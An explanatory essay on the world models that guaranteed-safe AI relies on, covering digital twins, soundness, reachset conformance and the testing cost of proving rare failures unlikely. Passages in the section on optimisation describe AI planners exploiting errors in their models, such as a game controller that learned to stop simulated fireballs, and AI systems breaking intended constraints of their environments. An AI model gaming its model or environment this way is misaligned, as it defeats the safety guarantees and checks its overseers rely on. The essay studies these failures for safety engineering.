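# What digital twins and high-fidelity simulators show about the cost of world models for guaranteed-safe AI

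## What are digital twins, and why would guaranteed-safe AI need something like them?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers prove, relative to a mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings, that the system's actions stay within stated safety limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Such a proof only protects people if the model is right. A digital twin is a computer model of one particular real system, such as a single jet engine or a regional power grid. It keeps taking in data from that system, and people use it to make decisions about the system. Digital twins, like the simulators they grew out of, show what engineers have had to do to make a model of a real system good enough to act on.

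### World model, safety specification and verifier

An AI system that balances a power grid decides every few minutes which batteries to charge and which power stations to run harder, so that supply matches demand. The operator could test it on thousands of recorded days and still miss a dangerous combination of events. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives the example of a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cover cuts renewable output. A guaranteed-safe version of the system would add three components.

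The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For a grid, Dalrymple suggests requiring that voltage never drop below some level and that the operator always have some number of minutes of backup power. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the grid, it consists of equations that relate decisions about batteries and power stations to the resulting voltages and reserves, given the weather and what consumers do. The verifier uses the world model to check the AI system against the specification and produces a quantitative guarantee, which is ideally a formal proof but can also be a bound on the probability of failure.

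In a simple version, the world model gives a set *M*(*s*, *a*) of states that could follow each state *s* of the grid and each action *a*. The verifier has to prove that, given the AI system's decisions, no sequence of states permitted by *M* takes voltage or backup power below its limit. In Dalrymple's scheme, the AI system goes into service only after a separate program has checked the proof. Operators then keep comparing the real grid with the model's assumptions, because the guarantee no longer holds where the two disagree.

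*M* gives a set of next states because the probabilities of some outcomes are unknown (economists call this Knightian uncertainty). Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour in particular. For example, the model can allow every pattern of electricity demand within some range, without predicting when each household will plug in its car. The proof then has to cover all of those patterns.

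The world model also need not describe the whole world, but it needs enough detail to express the specification. Under the 2024 definition, it should cover every future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should err towards permitting too many outcomes rather than too few.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a small calculation that relates the accuracy of the world model to the safety of the AI system. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets the specification for *n* steps in the model, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps in a year. Dalrymple notes that standards for nuclear plants often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. For this bound alone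 to guarantee the same for the grid controller, ε would have to be about one in a billion. The bound is pessimistic, since plenty of wrong predictions do no harm, but it gives some idea of why the model might turn out to be the expensive part.

The grid controller is an illustration, and its main sponsor, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), now puts other work first. ARIA is a public funder of high-risk research. Dalrymple was running its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme when he wrote about blackouts, and he said that significant work remained before critical infrastructure could use the results. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA widened the programme from the control of physical systems to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, puts cybersecurity first and lists energy dispatch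 among the later applications.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | What plays the part of the world model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing explicit. Assumptions about the world sit in the training data and in the way developers built the AI system. |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator. |
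| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to specific models that humans have made. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps made with the help of machine learning, that human domain experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models that carry a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. |
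| 5 | Nothing. The specification has to hold in every possible world, so no model is necessary. |

A probabilistic causal model sets out what causes what, and with what probability, so a user can ask what would happen if someone intervened. A sound abstraction is a simplified model that includes every outcome the real system could produce.

Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers build by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, at Level 4 or 5. They add that scientists commonly use such models too, for instance to simulate epidemics or particle physics. That placement seems generous. An epidemic simulator rests on assumptions about how people meet and infect each other, and nobody derives those from physics. By the definitions in the table, the typical engineering simulator looks closer to Level 3, because experts wrote it and other experts have examined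 it, but it has no proof of soundness and often no probabilities. An argument that uses the cost of ordinary engineering models may therefore be using the cost of something well short of Level 4.

A single AI system can use different levels for different parts of its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine modelling a system's sensors at Level 5 and its interactions with people at a much lower level. They concede that engineers may not be able to build an accurate enough model of very complex surroundings, such as the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, by hand, in which case machine learning would have to produce it. For example, language models could write probabilistic programs, which could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

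### Digital twins, simulators and learned world models

The usual reference for the term is *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It defines a digital twin as a virtual construct that "mimics the structure, context, and behavior" of a real system, such as a machine, a living thing or a social organisation. The twin must also update dynamically with data from the physical system, be able to predict, and inform decisions that realise value. The report treats as central a two-way exchange in which measurements flow from the physical system to the model and decisions flow back, either automatically or through a person.

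The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from technology roadmapping at NASA, where it meant a simulation that mirrors the life of one particular flying vehicle. Weather forecasters had been merging live measurements with numerical models for much longer. The term is now used loosely, but Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, distinguish three types by how much is automated. Staff update a *digital model* by hand. A *digital shadow* takes in data automatically but has no assured automatic control over the physical system. A *digital twin* also has that control. Liu and David complain that people often label shadows as twins, so a price or an accuracy figure for a "digital twin" may refer to any of the three.

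Liu and David's grid twin models how the network behaves, how much of each resource is in use, and conditions such as temperature and light. It can extend to power plants, wind farms and households that sell solar power back to the grid. They add that any such model is valid only under a limited set of conditions, which engineers call its domain of validity.

A high-fidelity simulator is a detailed model of a kind of system and need not be linked to any particular instance. For example, a program that can compute power flows on any grid is a simulator. It becomes the core of a digital twin when an operator loads in the lines and transformers of one region, feeds it live meter readings and uses its forecasts to set reserves.

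Researchers in robotics and video generation use "world model" in another sense, to mean a neural network that has learned from data to predict what happens next, given an action. For instance, Google DeepMind's Genie learned from internet videos to generate game worlds that a user can play in. Meta's V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of internet video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan movements for a robot arm it had no data from. Such systems are Level 1 in the ranking above.

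Learned world models are attractive on cost. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, compared 200 papers on these models with the abilities of traditional simulators, and point out that a learned model doesn't need people to build geometry and calibrate physical parameters by hand for each new scene. But its output isn't guaranteed to obey physics. A physics engine can check conservation of energy at every step, while the evidence for a learned model is generally that its predictions look plausible. *World Models* (2026), another survey, also concludes that video generators learn regularities that correlate with physical behaviour without enforcing physical laws.

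Wang, Deng and colleagues' results also show a gap that matters more for a verifier. Of the 163 papers in their set that describe an implemented system, only 6 describe one that lets users query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. A specification about voltage can't be proved without a variable for voltage, and a model that outputs only video frames doesn't provide one.

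Learned and physics-based simulators also differ in what users have to take on trust. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Safe World Models* that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. An engineer can look up the physics simulator's explicit assumptions and check whether today's grid satisfies them.

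### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Three activities give people grounds to trust a computer model. The National Academies take their definitions of these activities from a 2012 National Research Council report.

*Verification* is the process of determining whether the code correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model. For the grid, that means checking that the program's voltages really are solutions to the power-flow equations, to a known numerical accuracy. The real grid does not come into it. (The verifier in guaranteed-safe AI does a different job with an unluckily similar name: it checks an AI system against a specification.)

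*Validation* is the process of determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". For a grid model, engineers compare predicted voltages with measured ones. The intended use matters because a model that is good enough for planning next year's maintenance may be useless for deciding what to do in the two seconds after a power station trips.

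*Uncertainty quantification* means estimating how far the model's results may be off and how much each source of error contributes. In the grid example, an engineer might find that most of the error in tomorrow's reserve forecast comes from the cloud forecast and very little from the line data. The operator would then know where to spend money on better measurements.

Engineers can do much of this before release for an ordinary simulator, but a digital twin needs repeated checks because the system it copies keeps changing. Someone may replace a sensor, connect a solar farm or start using the twin for a new kind of decision, and each change can invalidate earlier checks. The National Academies conclude that all three activities must be continual for digital twins, and that many of the resulting problems go beyond those traditional modelling has dealt with. They also advise choosing a level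 of detail that suits the decision, the available computing power and the acceptable cost. Their committee heard repeatedly that there is more publicity around digital twins than evidence of success, which is a reason to prefer documented budgets and measured errors to vendors' claims.

### The inference from engineering costs

Guaranteed-safe AI needs world models that people can trust. Engineers have spent decades modeling machines whose physics they understand and whose parts they designed themselves. If those models are expensive and still contain errors, world models for AI safety will probably cost at least as much, since they may have to cover messier things than machines.

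The cost of building a world model also affects whether people adopt guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe systems could stay competitive with AI systems without guarantees. But if a grid operator needs ten years and a large modelling team before it can switch on a guaranteed-safe controller, it may well buy one without guarantees or keep its human operators. Advocates and critics also dispute whether adequate world models are possible at all, which is a separate question.

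The inference can overstate or understate the cost. It may overstate it because a safety model can be less precise. An engine twin that schedules maintenance has to predict wear quite closely to be useful, while a safety model of a grid can use wide ranges as long as safety can still be proved. Some applications also hardly involve the physical world. For an AI system that translates programs between programming languages, Dalrymple and colleagues' world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Future models may also cost less than past ones. In a thesis for ARIA, Ammann hopes that AI-assisted tools will make formal modelling cheaper and more reusable.

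It may also understate the cost. A medical diagnosis agent, at the other end of Dalrymple and colleagues' list of applications, needs a world model that includes the human body, and no engineering firm has had to model the body to the standard of a proof. Capable AI systems will also tend to create unprecedented situations, which push the model towards the edge of the range in which it is valid.

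AI systems also use models differently from people. A maintenance engineer who gets an odd prediction from an engine twin can inspect the engine. An automated planner searches through many possible actions for the one that scores best in the model. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety that such a search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model that has served human users well for years may therefore need much more validation before a planner can rely on it.

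## Is an accurate simulator enough for a safety guarantee?

A simulator can have a small average error on recorded data and still be useless for a safety guarantee. The guarantee fails as soon as the real system does something harmful that the model ruled out, even if the model was nearly perfect the rest of the time. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, imagine a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from its sensors. Its model may predict everything else in the room correctly, but it predicts a clear path where the obstacle is, and the planner takes that path.

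*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) explains that the usual methods for fitting engineering models minimise average prediction error, which puts no bound on how far the real system can deviate from the model. A safety guarantee needs a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows every outcome the real system can produce, even if it also allows many that the system cannot.

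### What soundness requires

Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness with three functions. The real dynamics *f* take a state of the world to a probability distribution over next states. The abstraction *a* takes a real state to the simplified states that can stand for it. The simplified model *g* takes a simplified state to a distribution over simplified next states. The abstraction is sound if

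*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*

where each side runs from left to right. On the left, the world takes a step and the abstraction simplifies the result. On the right, the abstraction simplifies the current state and the model takes the step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side allows for everything on the left. In words, abstracting the true next state must land inside what the abstract model permits.

In the deterministic case, each state *x* of the world has a single next state *f*(*x*), and the simplified model gives a set *G* of permitted next states. Soundness then requires that *a*(*f*(*x*)) belong to *G*(*a*(*x*)) for every *x*. For example, if the abstraction *a* rounds temperatures down to whole degrees and a tank at 20.4 degrees goes to 21.2, the model must permit 21 as a successor of 20. It must also permit the rounded successor of every other temperature that rounds down to 20, under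 every heater setting, including settings nobody has recorded.

If the condition holds at each step, every real history of the tank corresponds to some history that the model permits. So if the verifier shows that no permitted history is unsafe, no real one is either, provided that the model's set of starting states includes the real one and the abstraction never represents an unsafe state as safe. The starting state can be hard to establish. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to determine toxicity.

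A sound model can also permit behavior that never occurs in the real system. A model that allows any temperature at any time is sound, but the verifier can prove nothing useful with it. Tighter sets let the verifier prove more, so precision still matters, but the model must remain sound because the verifier can prove false claims with an unsound one.

### A tank with a half-degree error

Let *x* be the number of degrees by which a heated tank is warmer than the room, and let *u* be the heat, also in degrees, that a controller adds at each step. The engineers' model is

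*x*′ = 0.9*x* + *u*

so the tank loses a tenth of its excess heat per step. They compare the model's one-step predictions with a thermometer and never find an error above 0.5 degrees.

Over many steps the errors build up. Nine tenths of the old error carries over and up to half a degree of new error joins it, so the gap between model and tank can be 0.5 degrees after one step, 0.95 after two and about 1.36 after three. The total can never exceed

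0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 degrees.

Suppose the safety specification requires the tank to stay at most 38 degrees above the room, and the controller adds 3.2 degrees per step. In the model, the temperature settles at 32 degrees above the room. The verifier adds the 5 degrees and gets 37, which is within the limit, so the proof succeeds.

Suppose the true one-step error can be as large as 0.8 degrees. The same sum then gives 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8 degrees, and the tank may reach 40 degrees. The guarantee that relied on a bound of 5 degrees is false, although every line of its proof is correct.

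Careful engineers could easily make this mistake. Suppose the real tank keeps 92% of its excess heat per step, while the model's figure is 90%. The one-step error is then 0.02*x*, which stays within 0.5 degrees as long as the tank is at most 25 degrees above the room. Every test in that range would confirm the bound. If operators had always kept the tank 10 to 20 degrees above the room, years of records would show errors of only 0.2 to 0.4 degrees. But at 40 degrees above the room, where this tank settles when the controller adds 3.2 degrees per step, the error is 0.8 degrees, always in the same direction. A different model with a typical error of 0.45 degrees and a true maximum of 0.5 would look worse in those records, but it would support the guarantee.

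Feedback makes the problem less severe. If the controller restarts its forecast from each thermometer reading, errors accumulate only over the period it plans ahead. A runtime monitor adds a second defence if it switches to a simpler backup controller when readings leave the predicted range.

### How small the chance of a model error has to be

Engineers often can't establish a bound that always holds, but they may be able to say that violations are improbable. In that case, Dalrymple and colleagues' result applies, and the probability of *n* safe steps is at least (1 − ε)^*n*, where ε is the chance of a model error at each step.

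For a controller that acts every 4 seconds, a year has 7,884,000 steps. To be 99% confident of a safe year from this bound alone, ε has to satisfy

(1 − ε)^7,884,000 ≥ 0.99

which gives an ε of about 1.3 in a billion. For comparison, a model that is right at 99.9% of steps gives a bound of 41% after one hour and less than one in a billion after a day.

An error rate of 1.3 in a billion steps is about one wrong step per century. The length of the step hardly matters here, since a controller that acts every five minutes could have a larger ε per step but would still be allowed only one wrong step per century. Demonstrating such a rate by observation alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three centuries without an error, and the system would have to stay the same throughout.

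The requirement looks less hopeless if the model predicts a set of possible next states. Such a model is wrong only when the real next state falls outside the set, so engineers can lower ε by widening the set. If errors followed a bell curve, a band of three standard deviations either side would miss about 1 step in 370, and doubling its width would reduce that to roughly one or two in a billion. But this calculation holds only if the bell curve still describes errors that rare, and there is usually no data on them. The tank's 0.8-degree error came from running it hotter than before, and the scatter in the old records would not have revealed it.

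### Optimisation finds the model's errors

The value of ε also has to be right for the situations the AI system brings about, which may differ a lot from those in the records.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans. The model's score for each plan is off by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score, which is on average about 3.2 standard deviations too high. So even though the model's errors average out to zero across all the plans, it greatly overrates the one the planner carries out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model" for this reason. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that ordinary prediction error is measured on sampled inputs, while a planner concentrates on inputs where the errors make a plan look better,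 however rare those inputs are in the data.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict a game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, then trained a controller inside the network's version of the game. In some runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. In one configuration, the network could not switch into the mode where fireballs form, so policies learned there got a perfect score of 2100 most of the time but did worse than a random policy in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to such controllers usually visiting states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

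This was a small learned model, and a hand-written simulator would at least have explicit rules for fireballs, but the general behaviour is not confined to one game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that reached surprising solutions, including some that broke the intended constraints of their training environments in ways developers had thought impossible. We can't infer from a curated set of anecdotes how common this is.

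*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) approaches the question mathematically. Let *J*(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π in the real world and *J*′(π) its expected reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) but *J*′(π′) > *J*′(π)

which means that the model prefers the policy that is really worse. If the planner may choose any policy, including ones that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real world does or gives them all the same value. A similar result holds for other large sets of policies. Restricting the planner to a finite list does not guarantee an escape either, although the paper does derive a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of the property holds.

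The theorem is less damaging for guaranteed-safe AI than its title suggests, because it concerns rankings by reward and even the smallest reversal counts. If a grid controller picks the second-cheapest safe schedule because its model's fuel prices are slightly wrong, the model is exploitable by this definition, but nobody is in danger. A sound model can also rank policies wrongly and still support a guarantee, because every real outcome of the chosen policy is among the outcomes the verifier checked. The theorem mainly undermines the plan of taking a very accurate simulator, optimising hard against it and trusting the result.

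There is also some evidence that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the return that several planners predicted with the return they received. All of them overestimated it, by a little over 2 units of reward on 10-step plans and about 2.5 on 30-step plans. Much of this error was expected from the way the values were fitted. A planner that combined gradient-based optimisation with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone. This is mildly reassuring, but the result concerns average reward, and a safety guarantee depends on the worst cases.

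Developers can also keep the search close to familiar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) does this for a robot by centring the planner's candidates on what the robot's existing policy would do. The paper reports that this reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it.

In the example, operators kept the tank at 10 to 20 degrees. A controller rewarded for hot water heats it to the highest temperature the proof allows, where the error bound is false, so the guarantee can fail without a clever exploit. If the bound held at every temperature and heater setting, the controller could not find an unsafe action that the verifier would accept, however hard it searched.

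### Fitting error bounds to measurements

Reachset conformance is one systematic way to derive bounds like the tank's half degree. A model's reachable set at a given time is the set of all outputs it permits at that time. The model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains the real system's reachable set at every time step, in every possible test case. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues credit the idea to Althoff and Dolan (2012) and its formal definition to Roehm and colleagues (2016). According to Lützow and Althoff's *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the real system.

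To fit the bounds, engineers start with an ordinary model built from physics or data. They add unknown but bounded terms wherever the model might be wrong, for example in the heat loss and the thermometer. A linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, then finds the bounds that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement. The original equations can remain somewhat inaccurate. In one experiment, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff simulated a pendulum 5% longer than the one in their model and used the bounds to account for the difference.

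Linear models make this simpler still, because the size of a linear model's reachable set is the same in every test case. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) relies on this property to avoid computing the size separately for each case.

Reachset conformance is enough for a specification such as "the tank never exceeds 38 degrees", but not for one about sequences, such as "if voltage drops, it recovers within two seconds". Each measurement can lie inside its own reachable set even though the model could never produce the whole sequence. For these specifications, engineers need the stricter trace conformance, which requires that the model can reproduce every complete output sequence of the real system. That usually means a richer model or wider bounds.

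Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tried reachset conformance on a test bench for car brakes. They recorded eight braking runs from 100 km/h, with the disk dry, wet or previously corroded. When they fitted a separate conventional model to each run, the parameters varied a lot, with one ranging from 2.2 to 4.1. A single conventional model fitted to six of the runs had a mean squared pressure error 8 to 17 times that of the individual models. They then added six uncertainty terms to this inaccurate model and fitted bounds on those terms to the same six runs. The resulting reachable sets contained all six runs and the two they had held back.

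That is encouraging, but the formal guarantee from six runs is very weak. If engineers fit *p* bounds to *m* tests, the expected probability that the model covers a new test is at least

1 − *p* / (*m* + 1).

With six bounds and six tests, that is 1/7, or about 14%. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would require considerably more tests, under a wider range of conditions and with varied brake commands.

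More tests can support a stronger statistical guarantee, but they can't prove exact conformance. Exact conformance is a claim about all possible test cases, so it "cannot be certified from finite data", as Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff write. For their pendulum, with five bounds to fit, 500 recorded runs are enough to conclude with very high confidence that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Reaching 98% takes about 1,160 runs. The number of runs needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the permitted error rate, so an error rate of one in a billion would take billions of runs.

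The statistical guarantee seems to work when its assumptions hold. In 2,400 repetitions with simulated pendulum data, coverage fell below the guaranteed level 5 times, fewer than the 24 the theory allowed for. The main assumption is that the tests and later use come from the same probability distribution. If engineers design special test manoeuvres, the guarantee covers manoeuvres of that design, not everyday operation. The assumption is also hard to maintain once a planner chooses unusual actions because they score well in the model, so the guarantee gives least protection against the model errors that optimisation tends to exploit.

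Small changes to the system can also break the assumption. On the brake bench, the researchers doubled one setting in the pressure controller's software and recorded a ninth run. Pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the old reachable sets did not fully cover the rise. The researchers were able to repair the model by widening two of the bounds, without starting again. But they had only one recording of the modified brake, and they widened the bounds to cover it, so the fit is weak evidence that the repaired model would cover another recording.

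### Coarser models and rare conditions

An engineer can sometimes get bounds from a simple physical limit instead of fitting them to data, and a sound model may then take much less work to build than a digital twin. Suppose she knows only that the tank loses at least 5% of its excess heat per step. She doesn't need years of thermometer data or an accurate heat-loss figure. The worst case is *x*′ = 0.95*x* + *u*, which settles at *u*/0.05, so the tank stays within 38 degrees if it starts below that limit and the controller never adds more than 1.9 degrees per step.

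This restriction limits performance. The real tank loses 8% per step, so under the restriction it only reaches about 24 degrees above room temperature. That may be fine for a tank, but a power company that had to keep half its capacity idle to satisfy a proof might well decide that a better model was worth paying for.

Coarse models can also save work when a product has many variants. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues count 96 combinations of operating conditions for the brake. Conventional models would need separate data, fitting and validation for each combination, while one conformant model can cover them all. They also prove that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole. With ten parts in three versions each, engineers could analyse 30 part versions separately instead of 59,049 complete systems. The combined model is usually looser than one fitted to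 the whole system, because each part adds its own safety margin.

The work saved by leaving out detail may then be needed to cover rare conditions. Suppose the room's ventilation fails for one day a year, and on that day the tank loses only 4% of its excess heat per step. A digital twin that predicts the tank's average energy use can ignore this, because it affects only one day in 365 and the twin can recalibrate from new readings. But on that day the sound model's 5% limit is false, and the supposedly safe heater setting takes the tank towards 47.5 degrees. The engineer has to lower the limit to 4% and run the tank cooler all year, or make sure that the heater switches off when the ventilation fails. In either case she first has to know that the ventilation can fail.

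Testing such conditions takes deliberate effort. The brake researchers exposed a disk to water and stored it for several days to get one run with a corroded disk. That run would barely change an average over thousands of ordinary stops, but it could set the bound for a sound model.

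## What makes up the cost of a model people can trust?

The brake researchers could refit their model repeatedly at almost no cost, but a single run with a corroded disk took several days to prepare. The cost of most engineering models divides in a similar way. Some of the work happens on a computer, where tools keep getting faster and anyone can copy a finished program. The rest requires somebody to measure a real system, often under conditions that are slow, expensive or dangerous to produce. Safety guarantees add most to the cost of measurement, because the number of tests grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability that engineers want to rule out.

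### Six steps from equations to upkeep

Even a model of the heated tank involves every kind of work that goes into a model of a power station.

| Step | Work for the heated tank | What the cost mainly grows with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the equations | Deciding that heat loss through the walls matters and evaporation doesn't | Expert time |
| Obtaining parameters | Measuring how fast the tank cools | Physical measurement |
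| Writing and verifying code | Programming the equation and checking the program against a solution worked out by hand | Size and complexity of the software |
| Running validation experiments | Comparing predictions with thermometer readings across heater settings and weather | Physical measurement |
| Quantifying uncertainty | Running the model with many plausible cooling rates | Computing, plus measurements of how much real tanks vary |
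| Keeping the model current | Measuring again after someone replaces the insulation | Both software and measurement, for as long as the model is in use |

Modellers at Sandia National Laboratories, which simulates nuclear weapons for the US government, start by assessing what their existing simulations can and can't do for the intended use. *Uncertainty Quantification's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning* (2017) describes the procedure, including a table that ranks physical phenomena by importance. This step is cheap compared with experiments, but if the experts wrongly leave out an effect such as evaporation, they may only find out from an expensive test or an accident.

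Parameters are harder to get. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, distinguish tests of single components or subsystems from tests of the complete system. They credit a model calibrated on component tests with more predictive capability than one that fits the data equally well but had to be adjusted to match whole-system tests. A likely reason is that a parameter adjusted to the whole system can compensate for an error elsewhere in the model, and the fit then fails when conditions change.

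Developers can verify code without laboratory experiments by running the program on problems with known solutions and checking that the numerical error shrinks at the predicted rate as the computational grid gets finer. For many common methods, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to about a quarter, and a slower improvement suggests a bug. Later users of the program benefit from this work, but they still have to estimate the numerical error in their own calculations. In the strictest practice that Oberkampf and colleagues describe, independent analysts also reproduce the important simulations. Inadequate verification makes comparisons with experiments less reliable too, since a numerical error can cancel an error in the physics and make a bad model agree with the measurements.

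Validation experiments form a hierarchy, from separate components up to the complete system. Engineers have to record the conditions of each experiment and estimate its measurement errors, or they can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the model or the instruments. Someone still has to run the experiments, though better software can help engineers choose which ones to run.

Uncertainty quantification requires both computing and physical data. If one simulation takes an hour and the analysis needs 10,000 of them, it takes 10,000 hours of computing. A surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator, can replace most of those runs, but the slow simulator first has to generate its training data. The National Academies call the cost of generating enough of that data "prohibitive" and criticize many papers on surrogates for not reporting it properly, so published speedups can overstate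 how much computing a surrogate saves. The analysis needs physical data because some inputs have to be measured. For example, a simulation can show how a structure's strength depends on its welds, but somebody has to measure how much real welds vary.

For a digital twin, the last step includes repeating earlier checks as the system changes. In *The role of computational science in digital twins*, Willcox and Segundo wrote in 2024 that repeating them was not yet computationally feasible for twins that update in real time. Willcox chaired the National Academies committee on digital twins.

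### How many tests without a failure

Suppose engineers want evidence that a model fails with probability below *p* per test, where a failure means that the real system does something the model ruled out. They run *n* independent tests and see no failure. If the failure probability were really *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. They want this chance to be no larger than *a*, the chance of being wrong that they are willing to accept, so

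(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ *a*.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1/*a*) / (−ln(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, −ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly *p*, so the requirement is

*n* ≥ ln(1/*a*) / *p*.

At 95% confidence, *a* is 0.05 and ln(1/*a*) is about 3. Supporting a failure probability of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tests, and one in a million takes about 3 million. If failures happen at a constant rate over time, the formula gives hours of testing instead of a number of tests. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

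Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure probability is below p takes about 3/p independent tests with no failures. Raising the confidence to 99% only changes the 3 to 4.6, whereas making p ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests. If each test costs $1,000, showing at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001 costs about $3 million, and showing that it is below one in a million costs about $3 billion.

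These figures assume that no test fails. If one test fails and the engineers keep the same model, they need about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support 0.001. If they correct the model, the earlier results are not an independent test of the new version. The tests also have to represent the conditions in which people will use the model. A thermometer that records the tank's temperature every second produces 3,600 readings an hour, but if nobody touches the heater, those readings amount to roughly one test.

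In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in systems such as flight controls. If the requirement is at most a one in a billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, or about one in ten billion per hour, a single copy that just meets it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten thousand copies would shorten the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

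They also checked whether developers could reach the target by fixing bugs and extrapolating the trend. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. On the fitted trend, each removal cut that chance to about a quarter of its previous value. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 removals. But rarer bugs take longer to find, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Modellers who correct errors as they find them have the same problem, because the remaining errors seldom appear.

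Faster testing helps in a few cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, since slow systems usually do more computing per input and testers also have to work out whether each answer is correct. World models are harder to test quickly because validation requires the real system's response, and a power grid takes a full day to produce a day of data. Engineers can sometimes speed up the physical process, as the brake researchers did by wetting their disk, but then they have to assume that accelerated corrosion affects a brake in the same way as normal corrosion.

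None of this is controversial among reliability specialists. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding class but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

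### Replacing tests with physical knowledge

Engineers make credible claims about very rare failures by combining a moderate number of tests with knowledge of how the system works.

Heat loss through a wall is roughly proportional to the temperature difference across it. An engineer who relies on this law doesn't have to test the tank at every temperature, because she needs only one number, the cooling rate, and can measure it at any convenient temperature. The law also helps her learn more from old records. In the earlier example, someone who plotted the model's errors against temperature would see them grow in proportion, suspect that its cooling rate was wrong, and predict the 0.8-degree error at 40 degrees without heating the tank that far.

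In exchange, she has to assume that the law still holds at 40 degrees. An open tank loses extra heat through evaporation as it gets hotter, so the error is safe, but if the ventilation fails, the error is dangerous.

Knowing a system's structure can reduce the testing needed even further. Suppose the tank overheats only if its controller and a separate safety switch both fail in the same hour, and staff repair a single failed part within the hour. If the two parts fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so the tank overheats less than once in a billion hours if each part fails less than about once in 31,600 hours. Showing this at 95% confidence for each part takes about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 copies can complete in 40 days.

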